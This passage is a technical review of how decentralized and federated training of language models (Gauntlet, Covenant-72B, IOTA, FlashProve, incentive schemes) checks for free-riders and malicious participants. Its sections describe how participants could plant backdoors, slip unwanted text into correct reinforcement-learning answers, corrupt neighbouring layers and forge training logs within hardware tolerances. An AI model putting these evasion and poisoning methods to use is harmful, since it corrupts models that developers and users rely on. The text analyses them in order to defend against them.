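That run trained a language model with 1.2 billion parameters for 20,000 rounds on educational web pages. Anyone could join without approval. The organisers supplied a training script that processed about 400,000 tokens per participant per round, but participants could change it to process more. The validators compared five participants in each round.

The resulting model was about as good as one trained conventionally for the same number of steps. Both models scored 51.0% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right continuation for a text. Of two other tests, the openly trained model did 0.5 points worse on one and 0.3 points better on the other. Its loss fell faster than the conventional model's during the first half of the run, which suggests that payment encouraged participants to process more data or improve their settings. The open run may have used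 more data (an estimated 100 to 200 billion tokens, compared with 120 billion), so these results do not show that it was equally efficient.

A separate simulation tested the rating on three participants. One trained on twice the normal amount of data, one trained on the normal amount, and one paused for three rounds and then continued from an outdated model. Their ratings soon separated in the expected order.

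None of the three was trying to cheat. Lidin and colleagues do not report how often the test of assigned data caught copied updates, how often it penalized honest participants, or how many identities belonged to the same person. They say that scaling updates to the same length greatly reduced the impact of bad participants, but give no figures. They acknowledge that some malicious behaviour may go undetected, and that one bad update can do damage before the participant's score falls.

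Like other tests on ordinary data, Gauntlet's loss test could miss a backdoor. The assigned-data test would also miss it if the attacker had trained on the assigned data too.

### Covenant-72B

Covenant-72B applied Gauntlet to a much larger model, with 72 billion parameters and about 1.1 trillion tokens of training text. Anyone could register, but few could afford to do the work, because each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, which are expensive data-centre processors. This requirement also made it costly to run several working identities. Each round had 20 minutes of training and about 70 seconds of communication.

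On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in a round, and the network used 16.9 of them. The network accepted at most 20 updates per round, so an average of at least 4.4 had to be left out even if they were all good. At most about three per round were left out while there was still room. The 7.5 updates left out in an average round were therefore not necessarily cheating that Gauntlet had caught. The report mentions failed checks and low quality as reasons for exclusion, and suspected copying as an example of bad faith, but gives no numbers for any of them.

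At least 70 identities contributed over the whole run. The report calls this a lower bound on the number of distinct participants, because an identity can change owners. But one owner can also hold several identities, so fewer than 70 people or companies may have taken part.

The table compares the model's accuracy, in per cent, with that of two older models of similar size trained in data centres. The research group LLM360 trained K2 on 1.4 trillion tokens, and Meta trained LLaMA-2-70B on 2 trillion.

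| Test | Covenant-72B | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| Continuing a text (HellaSwag) | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to (WinoGrande) | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

The comparison isn't controlled, since the models used different data and training methods. Covenant-72B's MMLU score, for example, rose from 62.5% to 67.1% during a short final phase on higher-quality data. Clark (2026) wrote in *ImportAI 449* that Covenant-72B would have been a pleasing model in 2023 or 2024 but might seem old-fashioned in 2026.

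Strangers can evidently train a large, useful model together under these conditions. It is much less clear how well Gauntlet would cope with determined attackers. The report includes no test that planted cheats and counted how many were caught, and no search for backdoors in the finished model. The model could score well on benchmarks even if the network were full of harmless free-riders or the model contained a backdoor that nobody had triggered.

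Gauntlet would also be hard to use in the kind of decentralized learning described in earlier sections, where each participant has its own model. An early version allowed participants' models to differ from the validator's. Lidin and colleagues could not easily tell whether a poor score came from a bad update or from the difference between the models, so they decided that everyone had to stay synchronized.

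### When each participant holds only some layers

Participants in Gauntlet need enough memory for the whole model. *INCENTIVISED ORCHESTRATED TRAINING ARCHITECTURE (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) proposes dividing the layers among participants so that smaller computers can help. Text enters at the first layer, and each participant processes what it receives and passes the intermediate results, called activations, to the next. The last participant calculates the loss, and corrections then travel back through the layers.

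No participant produces a complete update, so a validator cannot measure the effect of one. A bad participant can also make an honest one look responsible for an error. Suppose three participants each run one layer, and the layers multiply their inputs by 2, 3 and 0.5. An input of 1 becomes 2, then 6, then 3, which is the right answer. If the middle participant sends 12 instead of 6, the final result is 6. Training then pushes the last participant to lower its multiplier, although the multiplier was correct. The corrections for the first participant pass through the malicious one, which can corrupt them too.

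IOTA's validators look for cheating by repeating a participant's work. A validator follows a randomly chosen participant, processes the same inputs, and compares the results by cosine similarity. Participants do not know when a validator is following them. Those who pass receive a fixed reward for each batch they have processed, and the reward expires after a set time.

The same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware, so a check has to allow some tolerance. An attacker can try to stay within that tolerance. Cosine similarity also does not measure the length of a vector, so a check that used it alone would not detect a participant who doubled every number in its results.

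The other limitation is that validators observe only some of each participant's work. If they observe each participant in 5% of training periods, one who always cheats has about an 8% chance of going unobserved for 50 periods. One who cheats at random in a tenth of the periods has a 78% chance of never being observed cheating over the same 50 periods. Whether a given rate of checking deters cheating depends on what cheaters lose when caught, which the next section covers.

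Quinque and colleagues also propose CLASP, which estimates each participant's effect on the loss. Several participants hold copies of the same layer, and the data take different routes through them. If routes through one participant average a loss of 2.9 and other routes average 2.5, that participant is a suspect. CLASP can credit participants who never produce a complete update, but it too could miss a backdoor. The designers left it out of the first release because it still needed research.

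Checking work by repeating it also leaves less room for innovation. IOTA's participants must follow the prescribed calculation closely enough for a validator to reproduce it, whereas Gauntlet's participants can earn more by finding a better way to train. Allowing different methods also makes it harder to distinguish a clever shortcut from free-riding in Gauntlet.

### When participants share text

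Language models often get further training through reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and learns from the ones that score well. Participants can generate answers separately and exchange the text, which is far smaller than a model update.

A common training method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer counts as good or bad relative to the group's average. If two of four answers to a maths problem are correct, training makes the tokens in those two more likely and those in the other two less likely. The method gives credit to the whole answer, including parts unrelated to the solution. A malicious participant can therefore share a correct answer that also contains unwanted text, and other participants' models may learn both.

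A participant can insert passages into a text and leave its final answer correct, so checking the answer does not catch them. If everyone trains the same model, a recipient can run the text through its own copy and calculate the probability that copy assigns to each token. Inserted passages tend to have very low probabilities. This check is faster than generating the text again because the model can process all the tokens of a finished text at once.

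This works less well when participants train different models, since an honest answer from one model may be improbable under another. The recipient then has to judge the content, for example by using another language model to check for irrelevant or harmful material. *Hail to the Thief* (2025), a study from the decentralized computing company Gensyn, proposes separate defences for networks with identical and different models, and reports that at best they stopped 100% of attacks. An attacker who knows the check could look for harmful text that the model might plausibly have generated.

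### Repeating part of the work

A validator can check whether a participant performed the required calculation, rather than judge the result. The most direct way is to repeat the calculation, as in IOTA, but repeating every calculation would at least double the total work.

Refereed delegation reduces the amount of work the referee has to repeat. Two participants do the same job and compare their results. If the results differ, they look for the first step where they disagreed by comparing their work at the halfway point, then at the middle of the half where the disagreement began, and so on. For a job of 1,024 steps, ten comparisons are enough, and the referee repeats only the disputed step. The method requires that at least one participant is honest and that both computers produce exactly the same numbers when they do the job correctly. Lidin and colleagues cite Verde, a system of this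 kind for machine learning, but note that such methods check prescribed calculations and leave no room for participants to improve on them.

Proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, uses a log of the training run. The participant saves copies of its model at regular intervals and records the data it used in between. A checker selects some intervals, repeats the training from the saved model at the start of each, and compares the result with the next saved model. Faking a convincing log was supposed to require about as much work as real training.

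By 2023, two groups of researchers, one of which included several of the inventors, had refuted this assumption by finding ways to forge logs with less computation than honest training needs. The forgeries exploit the tolerance that allows for differences between computers. A forger can start with a finished model, invent earlier versions, and choose the steps between them so that each step passes the check. The checker could demand a closer match, but would then reject more honest logs from different hardware. Further research would have to show that no forgery requiring less computation than training fits within the tolerance, which is difficult because nobody fully understands how a neural network's parameters change during training.

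For compressed updates like Covenant-72B's, the log would also have to include the parts of earlier updates that the participant saved instead of sending. Otherwise, the checker could repeat the latest round of training perfectly and still get a different update.

### Cryptographic proof

A cryptographic proof can remove the need for a tolerance and for the validator to repeat the work. The participant does the calculation and produces a short piece of data that anyone can check. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, an incorrect calculation has a negligible chance of passing.

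Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype that shows the resources such proofs require for a large language model in November 2026. FlashProve proves inference, meaning that a particular model produced a particular response, but it does not prove training. The provider first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that fixes the model's exact parameters without revealing them. The provider then generates a proof for each response, and the user checks the proof against the commitment.

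Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that FlashProve can handle a model with 400 billion parameters, of which the model uses about 17 billion for each token. Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as producing the response with ordinary software, and about 94 times at the heaviest load. One H100 GPU proved about 110 tokens per second. A proof for 1,024 tokens, the most a single request can contain, was about 19 megabytes and took an ordinary processor 17 seconds to check. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports that FlashProve was orders of magnitude faster than earlier open-source systems on the same model.

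Training would take much more computation to prove. A participant in Covenant-72B processed almost 12 million tokens in each 20-minute round. Eight GPUs proving 110 tokens per second each would need 3.7 hours for the forward pass alone, in which the model makes its predictions. That estimate is for a model that uses 17 billion parameters per token, whereas Covenant-72B uses all 72 billion. The proof would also have to cover the backward pass, which calculates corrections to the parameters, and the step that applies them.

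The changing parameters alone make training hard to prove. FlashProve takes about 39 minutes to commit to a model, which is acceptable because the commitment covers about 16 million requests. But training changes the parameters at every step, and participants in Covenant-72B took 30 steps per round. A proof of training would need a much faster way to account for those changes.

Even a perfect proof of correct training would not prevent every kind of cheating, because a malicious participant can train correctly on poisoned data. The proof would also have to show that the participant used only its assigned data, and someone would still have to make sure that those data were harmless. Software bugs are another risk. Anthropic's researchers formally verified the protocol, but they do not promise that the paper, the verified version and the running program agree in every detail.

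### Who checks the validators?

Relying on validators requires much of the trust that decentralization was supposed to remove. Gauntlet allows several validators, who must deposit currency that they can lose if they misbehave. Bittensor combines their scores when it distributes payments. But in the version Lidin and colleagues describe, the validator with the largest deposit alone chooses the 15 participants whose updates enter the model. It also supplies the copy of the model that newcomers download. A malicious validator in that position could select its accomplices every round.

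Other participants could hardly reject a suspicious update. Anyone who rejected one would soon lose income, because the synchronization check penalizes participants whose models drift from the validator's. In D-PSGD, by contrast, each participant can decide which neighbours to average with.

IOTA is more openly centralized. An orchestrator assigns the layers, starts every stage of training and monitors all interactions. Quinque and colleagues chose this over direct exchange because it makes participants easier to check and pay. Gauntlet's participants also depend on a cloud storage company to exchange updates, and training stops if that service fails.

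Outsiders can inspect more of these networks than of ordinary federated learning. Gauntlet's updates are kept in public storage with reliable timestamps, and the validators' scores appear on the blockchain. Someone with enough GPUs could repeat much of the scoring and expose a validator who cheats, if the data used in the tests are also known. However, fewer people can afford to do this as models get larger.

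Control over payments can matter as much as control over the model. Covenant AI, the developer of Covenant-72B, left Bittensor in April 2026, a month after Clark discussed the model. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that the company's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of keeping effective control over a network billed as having no single owner. Dare alleged that Steeves had suspended payments to Covenant's parts of the network and shut down some of its infrastructure without agreement. Steeves, a co-author of the Gauntlet paper, responded publicly without addressing the allegations. Covenant AI said it would continue decentralized training elsewhere.

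## When do rewards and penalties make free-riding unprofitable?

If free-riders want to save money or effort, a network only has to make sure that they lose more than they save. It can sometimes do this even with a poor detector, because it doesn't have to catch every free-rider.

### How large the penalty must be

Suppose a round of honest training costs a participant $c$, and a participant loses $L$ whenever the detector flags it. The detector flags a free-rider with probability $p$ and an honest participant with probability $q$. Both receive a shared model worth $B$. On average, the honest participant ends the round with $B - c - qL$ and the free-rider with $B - pL$, so honesty pays at least as well when

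$$c \le (p-q)L$$

For example, suppose $c = 1$ and the detector catches only 20% of free-riding. If it wrongly flags honest participants 1.1% of the time, as Argus did on CIFAR-10, the penalty must be at least $1/0.189$, or about 5.3 times the cost of a round of training. The table shows how this minimum penalty changes with the detector.

| Free-riders flagged ($p$) | Honest participants flagged ($q$) | Smallest sufficient penalty | Average loss to an honest participant per round |
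|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 0 |
| 80% | 1.1% | 1.3 | 0.01 |
| 20% | 1.1% | 5.3 | 0.06 |
| 20% | 10% | 10 | 1.0 |
| 20% | 15% | 20 | 3.0 |

The last column matters because honest participants can leave if they lose too much to false alarms. With the smallest penalty that makes free-riding unprofitable, they lose an average of $c/(p/q-1)$ per round. For a given training cost $c$, this loss depends only on how many times more often the detector flags free-riders than honest participants. A larger penalty can make up for a low detection rate, but not for a detector that barely distinguishes the two groups. In the last row, honest participants lose three times as much to false alarms as they spend on training.

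In an earlier example, a detector flagged an honest participant with rare data in 31% of rounds. If the detector flags only 20% of replayed updates, that participant can reduce its penalties by replaying updates instead of training. Raising the penalty $L$ would give it more reason to cheat.

Some false alarms hardly affect deterrence because they are equally likely for everyone. If a faulty connection makes the detector flag everyone in an extra 5% of rounds, $p$ and $q$ both rise, and the difference between them falls only from 0.189 to 0.180. Legal theorists have debated the same point about convicting innocent people. In *Wrongful Convictions Do Lower Deterrence*, Garoupa and Rizzolli accept that such errors leave deterrence unchanged in some cases, but show that in general they weaken it.

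Penalties can also leave a group worse off. *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment* (2012) reports experiments in which people repeatedly contributed to a common good and could pay to punish each other. When they had accurate information about contributions, harsher punishments raised average earnings, even after subtracting the cost of punishing. When the information was imperfect, ordinary punishments lowered average earnings, and severe ones left them about the same as with no punishment.

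### Deposits, new identities and attackers

A penalty works only if the participant can't escape it. A flagged participant that can rejoin under a new name never loses more than the cost of a new identity. In the example above, joining would therefore have to cost at least as much as 5.3 rounds of training, perhaps through a deposit.

Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, derive a similar condition for a company that pays an outside provider to train a model. The provider leaves a deposit, and a committee later repeats randomly chosen parts of the training. If any part fails the check, the provider loses its pay $R$ and an amount $L$ from its deposit. In the notation used here, honesty pays when

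$$(p-q)(R+L) > c + (1-p)V$$

where $c$ is the cost that cheating saves and $V$ is any private benefit the provider gets if the cheating succeeds. For an ordinary free-rider, $V$ is zero. Lost pay counts towards the penalty, so a network that pays for good updates, as Gauntlet does, can ask for smaller deposits.

For an attacker who wants to plant a backdoor, $V$ may be large. If $V$ is 10 and the other numbers are unchanged, $R+L$ must exceed 47.6, nine times as much as for a free-rider. If the detector catches 95% of cheating, 1.6 is enough, because the attacker is more likely to pay and less likely to benefit. The formula assumes that an attack fails once the committee detects it. In decentralized learning, neighbours may have averaged in the bad update by the time they flag its sender, so the attacker benefits anyway, and losing the deposit won't deter one who values the damage more.

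As with IOTA's random checks, a provider that cheats in fewer parts of the training is less likely to get caught but also saves less.

OVIG compares the provider's gradients with the committee's, allowing for the differences that hardware causes in honest training. In tests, it caught every instance of four kinds of shortcut. In one, the provider used only nine of the ten small batches in a training step, a kind of partial effort that is hard to detect statistically. The whole system added 14.3% to the computation. To repeat the training, however, the committee needed the data, the starting model and the exact instructions, and hospitals that train together to keep their records private couldn't provide all of these.

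Penalties also depend on someone checking the work. Su and colleagues require the deduction from the deposit to cover at least the committee's fee. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a related system in which a result stands unless a challenger repeats the computation and disputes it before a deadline. This deters cheating only if enough challengers find the work worthwhile. Like these challengers, neighbours in a decentralized network are tempted to leave the checking to others.

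### When participants copy what pays

Huynh, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation-driven Cooperation in Lattice-based Decentralized Federated Learning through Evolutionary Game Theory*, simulated how cheating spreads among participants on a grid, where each exchanges models with four neighbours. The listed settings give a 50 by 50 grid, though the description of the method mentions 5 by 5. A cooperator shares the model it has trained. A defector also trains a model, but sends back the parameters it received instead of sharing the result.

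The table shows what a participant earns from one neighbour in a round.

| | Neighbour cooperates | Neighbour defects |
|---|---|---|
| Participant cooperates | $\alpha\,\Delta Q_{CC} - T - O$ | $-O$ |
| Participant defects | $\beta\,\Delta Q_{C} - T - O$ | $0$ |

Each $\Delta Q$ is the improvement in the model from that exchange, and counts as zero if the model gets worse. Training costs $T = 3$ and communication costs $O = 0.5$. The factor $\alpha$ is above 1 because two cooperators benefit from each other's work. The factor $\beta$, between 0 and 1, is the share of a cooperator's contribution that a defector can use.

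After a number of rounds, each participant $i$ picks a random neighbour $j$, compares their average earnings $f_i$ and $f_j$, and copies the neighbour's strategy with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.3\,(f_j-f_i)}}$$

A participant has an 82% chance of copying a neighbour's strategy if the neighbour earned 5 more, and a 50% chance if both earned the same. Participants therefore sometimes copy a strategy that earns the same as their own or less.

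Without reputations, the proportion of participants who cooperated fell from half to below 5%. Cooperating was worthwhile early in training, when the models were improving quickly, but became a net loss as the improvements shrank. If the improvement is zero, two cooperators each lose 3.5, while two defectors lose nothing.

A reputation score can discourage free-riding by multiplying a participant's gains and dividing its losses. The score starts at 1, rises by 0.1 when the participant cooperates, up to 1.5, and falls by 0.1 when the participant defects, down to 0.5. A gain of 4 becomes 6 at the highest score and 2 at the lowest, while a loss of 3 becomes 2 at the highest score and 6 at the lowest. With this rule, cooperation approached 100%, and the models' average accuracy rose from about 70% to 82%.

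It isn't clear why the remedy works so well. Multiplying and dividing can't turn a loss into a gain, so two cooperators with the best reputation still lose 2.3 each when their models have stopped improving. The result seems to depend on a separate reputation term that applies when two defectors meet, and Huynh and colleagues do not give its size.

The model also assumes perfect detection ($p = 1$ and $q = 0$), because it updates reputations according to what each participant really did. With the weak detector from the earlier example, a free-rider would go unflagged in 80% of rounds, and its reputation would rise by 0.06 per round on average until it neared the maximum. To prevent this, a flag would have to lower reputation by more than four times the amount that an unflagged round adds. If it lowered reputation by more than about 90 times that amount, honest participants' reputations would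 fall too.

### Models as the reward

The reputation bonus in the simulation comes from nowhere, but a real network has to give participants something of value. In 2025, Herath, Mahangade and Bagchi, in *A Lightweight Reputation-Based Mechanism for Incentivizing Cooperation in Decentralized Federated Learning*, used the models themselves as the reward. Each participant can send and request only a limited number of models per round, so it has to decide whose requests to answer. It ranks those who ask by the score

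$$S = (\beta_T T + \beta_R R)\,Q$$

where $Q$ is the share of its own requests that the other participant has answered, $T$ is the share of that participant's models that passed a MultiKrum screen, and $R$ is higher for those who ask less often. The weights $\beta_T$ and $\beta_R$ add up to 1. Suppose both are 0.5, and two participants each have a $T$ of 0.8 and an $R$ of 0.6. One that has answered 90% of requests scores 0.63, and one that has answered 30% scores 0.21.

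Herath and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 20 or 50 participants. Cooperative participants could send five models per round and selfish ones zero to four, while everyone could request eight. Selfish participants received fewer models and their own ended up less accurate, but they did better the more they sent. Everyone's record starts at zero, so a selfish participant gains nothing by returning under a new name.

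The mechanism never asks participants with slow connections to send more than they can, but it doesn't excuse them for sending less. The selfish participants in the tests differed from the others only in how many models they could send, so the mechanism would treat an honest clinic that can send only two models per round as selfish. This form of collaborative fairness disadvantages the participants with the fewest resources.

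A free-rider with a fast connection, however, could score very well without training by answering every request with the average of the models it has received. Its $Q$ would be perfect, and its $T$ would probably be high because MultiKrum favours updates close to the others. The score discourages participants from refusing to share, but it doesn't show whether they have trained.

### Asking participants what their data cost

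A network could ask less of participants with few resources, but then everyone would have a reason to understate their resources. *FACT or Fiction* (Bornstein, Mohamed and colleagues, 2024) presents FACT, a federated learning mechanism in which participants report their cost per training example and do best by reporting it truthfully.

A participant that uses $m$ examples, while the others use $M$ in total, has an overall loss of

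$$\frac{a}{m+M} + k\,m$$

where $k$ is its cost per example and $a$ depends on the training task. The first term is the model's error and the second is the participant's expense. With $a = 100$ and $k = 0.01$, a participant training alone does best with 100 examples, for a loss of 2. If nine others contribute 100 examples each, its loss is 1.1 if it does the same and only 0.11 if it contributes nothing.

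FACT removes this temptation with a penalty. The server uses the participant's reported cost to calculate how many examples the participant would use if it trained alone, $\sqrt{a/k}$, and sets the penalty so that using exactly that number is the participant's best option. A participant could still lower that number by exaggerating its cost. Reporting 0.04 instead of 0.01, for example, would halve it to 50.

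To discourage such lies, the server also charges every participant a fee. The penalty and the fee together equal an honest participant's entire gain from collaborating, which is 0.9 in this example. After training, the server puts participants into random groups of three. In each group, whoever reported the middle cost wins three times the average of the other participants' fees, and the two losers end up as well off as if they had trained alone.

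Bornstein and colleagues prove that each participant's best strategy is to report its true cost and use as much data as it would alone. The proof assumes that participants don't collude and that each believes any other participant's cost is equally likely to be higher or lower than its own. A participant with a median cost wins half the time, but one whose cost is higher than that of 90% of the others wins only 18% of the time. A small hospital that knows its data are unusually expensive could therefore improve its chances by reporting a lower cost, although the server would then expect more data from it.

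The experiments do not test this assumption. Participants did best when they were truthful, but Bornstein and colleagues drew the competing costs from a distribution centred on each participant's own true cost. FACT also needs a central server, and its theory covers only participants who have similar data and are not malicious. Most importantly for detection, the penalty depends on how much data each participant really used, which FACT assumes is known.

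### Comparing participants with random peers

Peer prediction rewards honest answers that nobody can check. It pays each person according to how their answer compares with someone else's. *Incentivizing High-quality Participation From Federated Learning Agents* (Pang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to models. Participants submit their models to a central server, which compares each one with a randomly chosen peer's.

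The aim is to get participants to collect more balanced data. Pang and colleagues measure imbalance, $\delta$, as half the sum of the differences between a participant's share of each class and the share the server wants. With ten equally important classes, a participant that holds only one of them has a $\delta$ of 0.9. The payment to participant $i$, compared with peer $j$, increases with

$$\frac{Q}{\Phi\delta_i^2 + \Phi\delta_j^2 + \Upsilon}$$

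where the server chooses $Q$, and $\Phi$ and $\Upsilon$ depend on the training task. The denominator is an upper limit on how much the two models' losses can differ on the server's own validation data. A participant therefore earns more when its own data and its peer's are balanced, but the server has to know how balanced they are.

Pang and colleagues prove that under certain conditions there is an equilibrium, a set of effort levels at which nobody gains by changing their own effort alone. If collecting data costs too much, everyone's best choice may be to make no effort. Their argument that free-riding cannot be an equilibrium assumes that only one equilibrium exists. If the server paid for similarity between the submitted models themselves, two free-riders who returned the same untrained model would match perfectly.

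People do exploit such rules. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a 2014 experiment in which participants could see what each combination of answers would pay. They soon coordinated on false answers that paid better, and were less truthful than people who had no financial reason to tell the truth. The game was unusually easy to exploit, but free-riders who can communicate might coordinate in a similar way.

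Even a mechanism that stops free-riding can waste effort. FACT makes everyone use as much data as they would alone, although a group may need less from each member, or more from those with rare data. Procaccia, Shao and Shapira (2025), in *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents*, study participants who need a certain accuracy and benefit differently from each other's data. Without coordination, even the best equilibrium can cost arbitrarily more than cooperation. Finding the cheapest division of the work is computationally hard, but the paper gives a fast approximation. Its payment scheme then covers exactly what each participant's examples cost, and the paper proves that nobody can gain by manipulating it. A decentralized network would still need a way to calculate the division, collect the money and confirm that participants had used the examples they were paid for.
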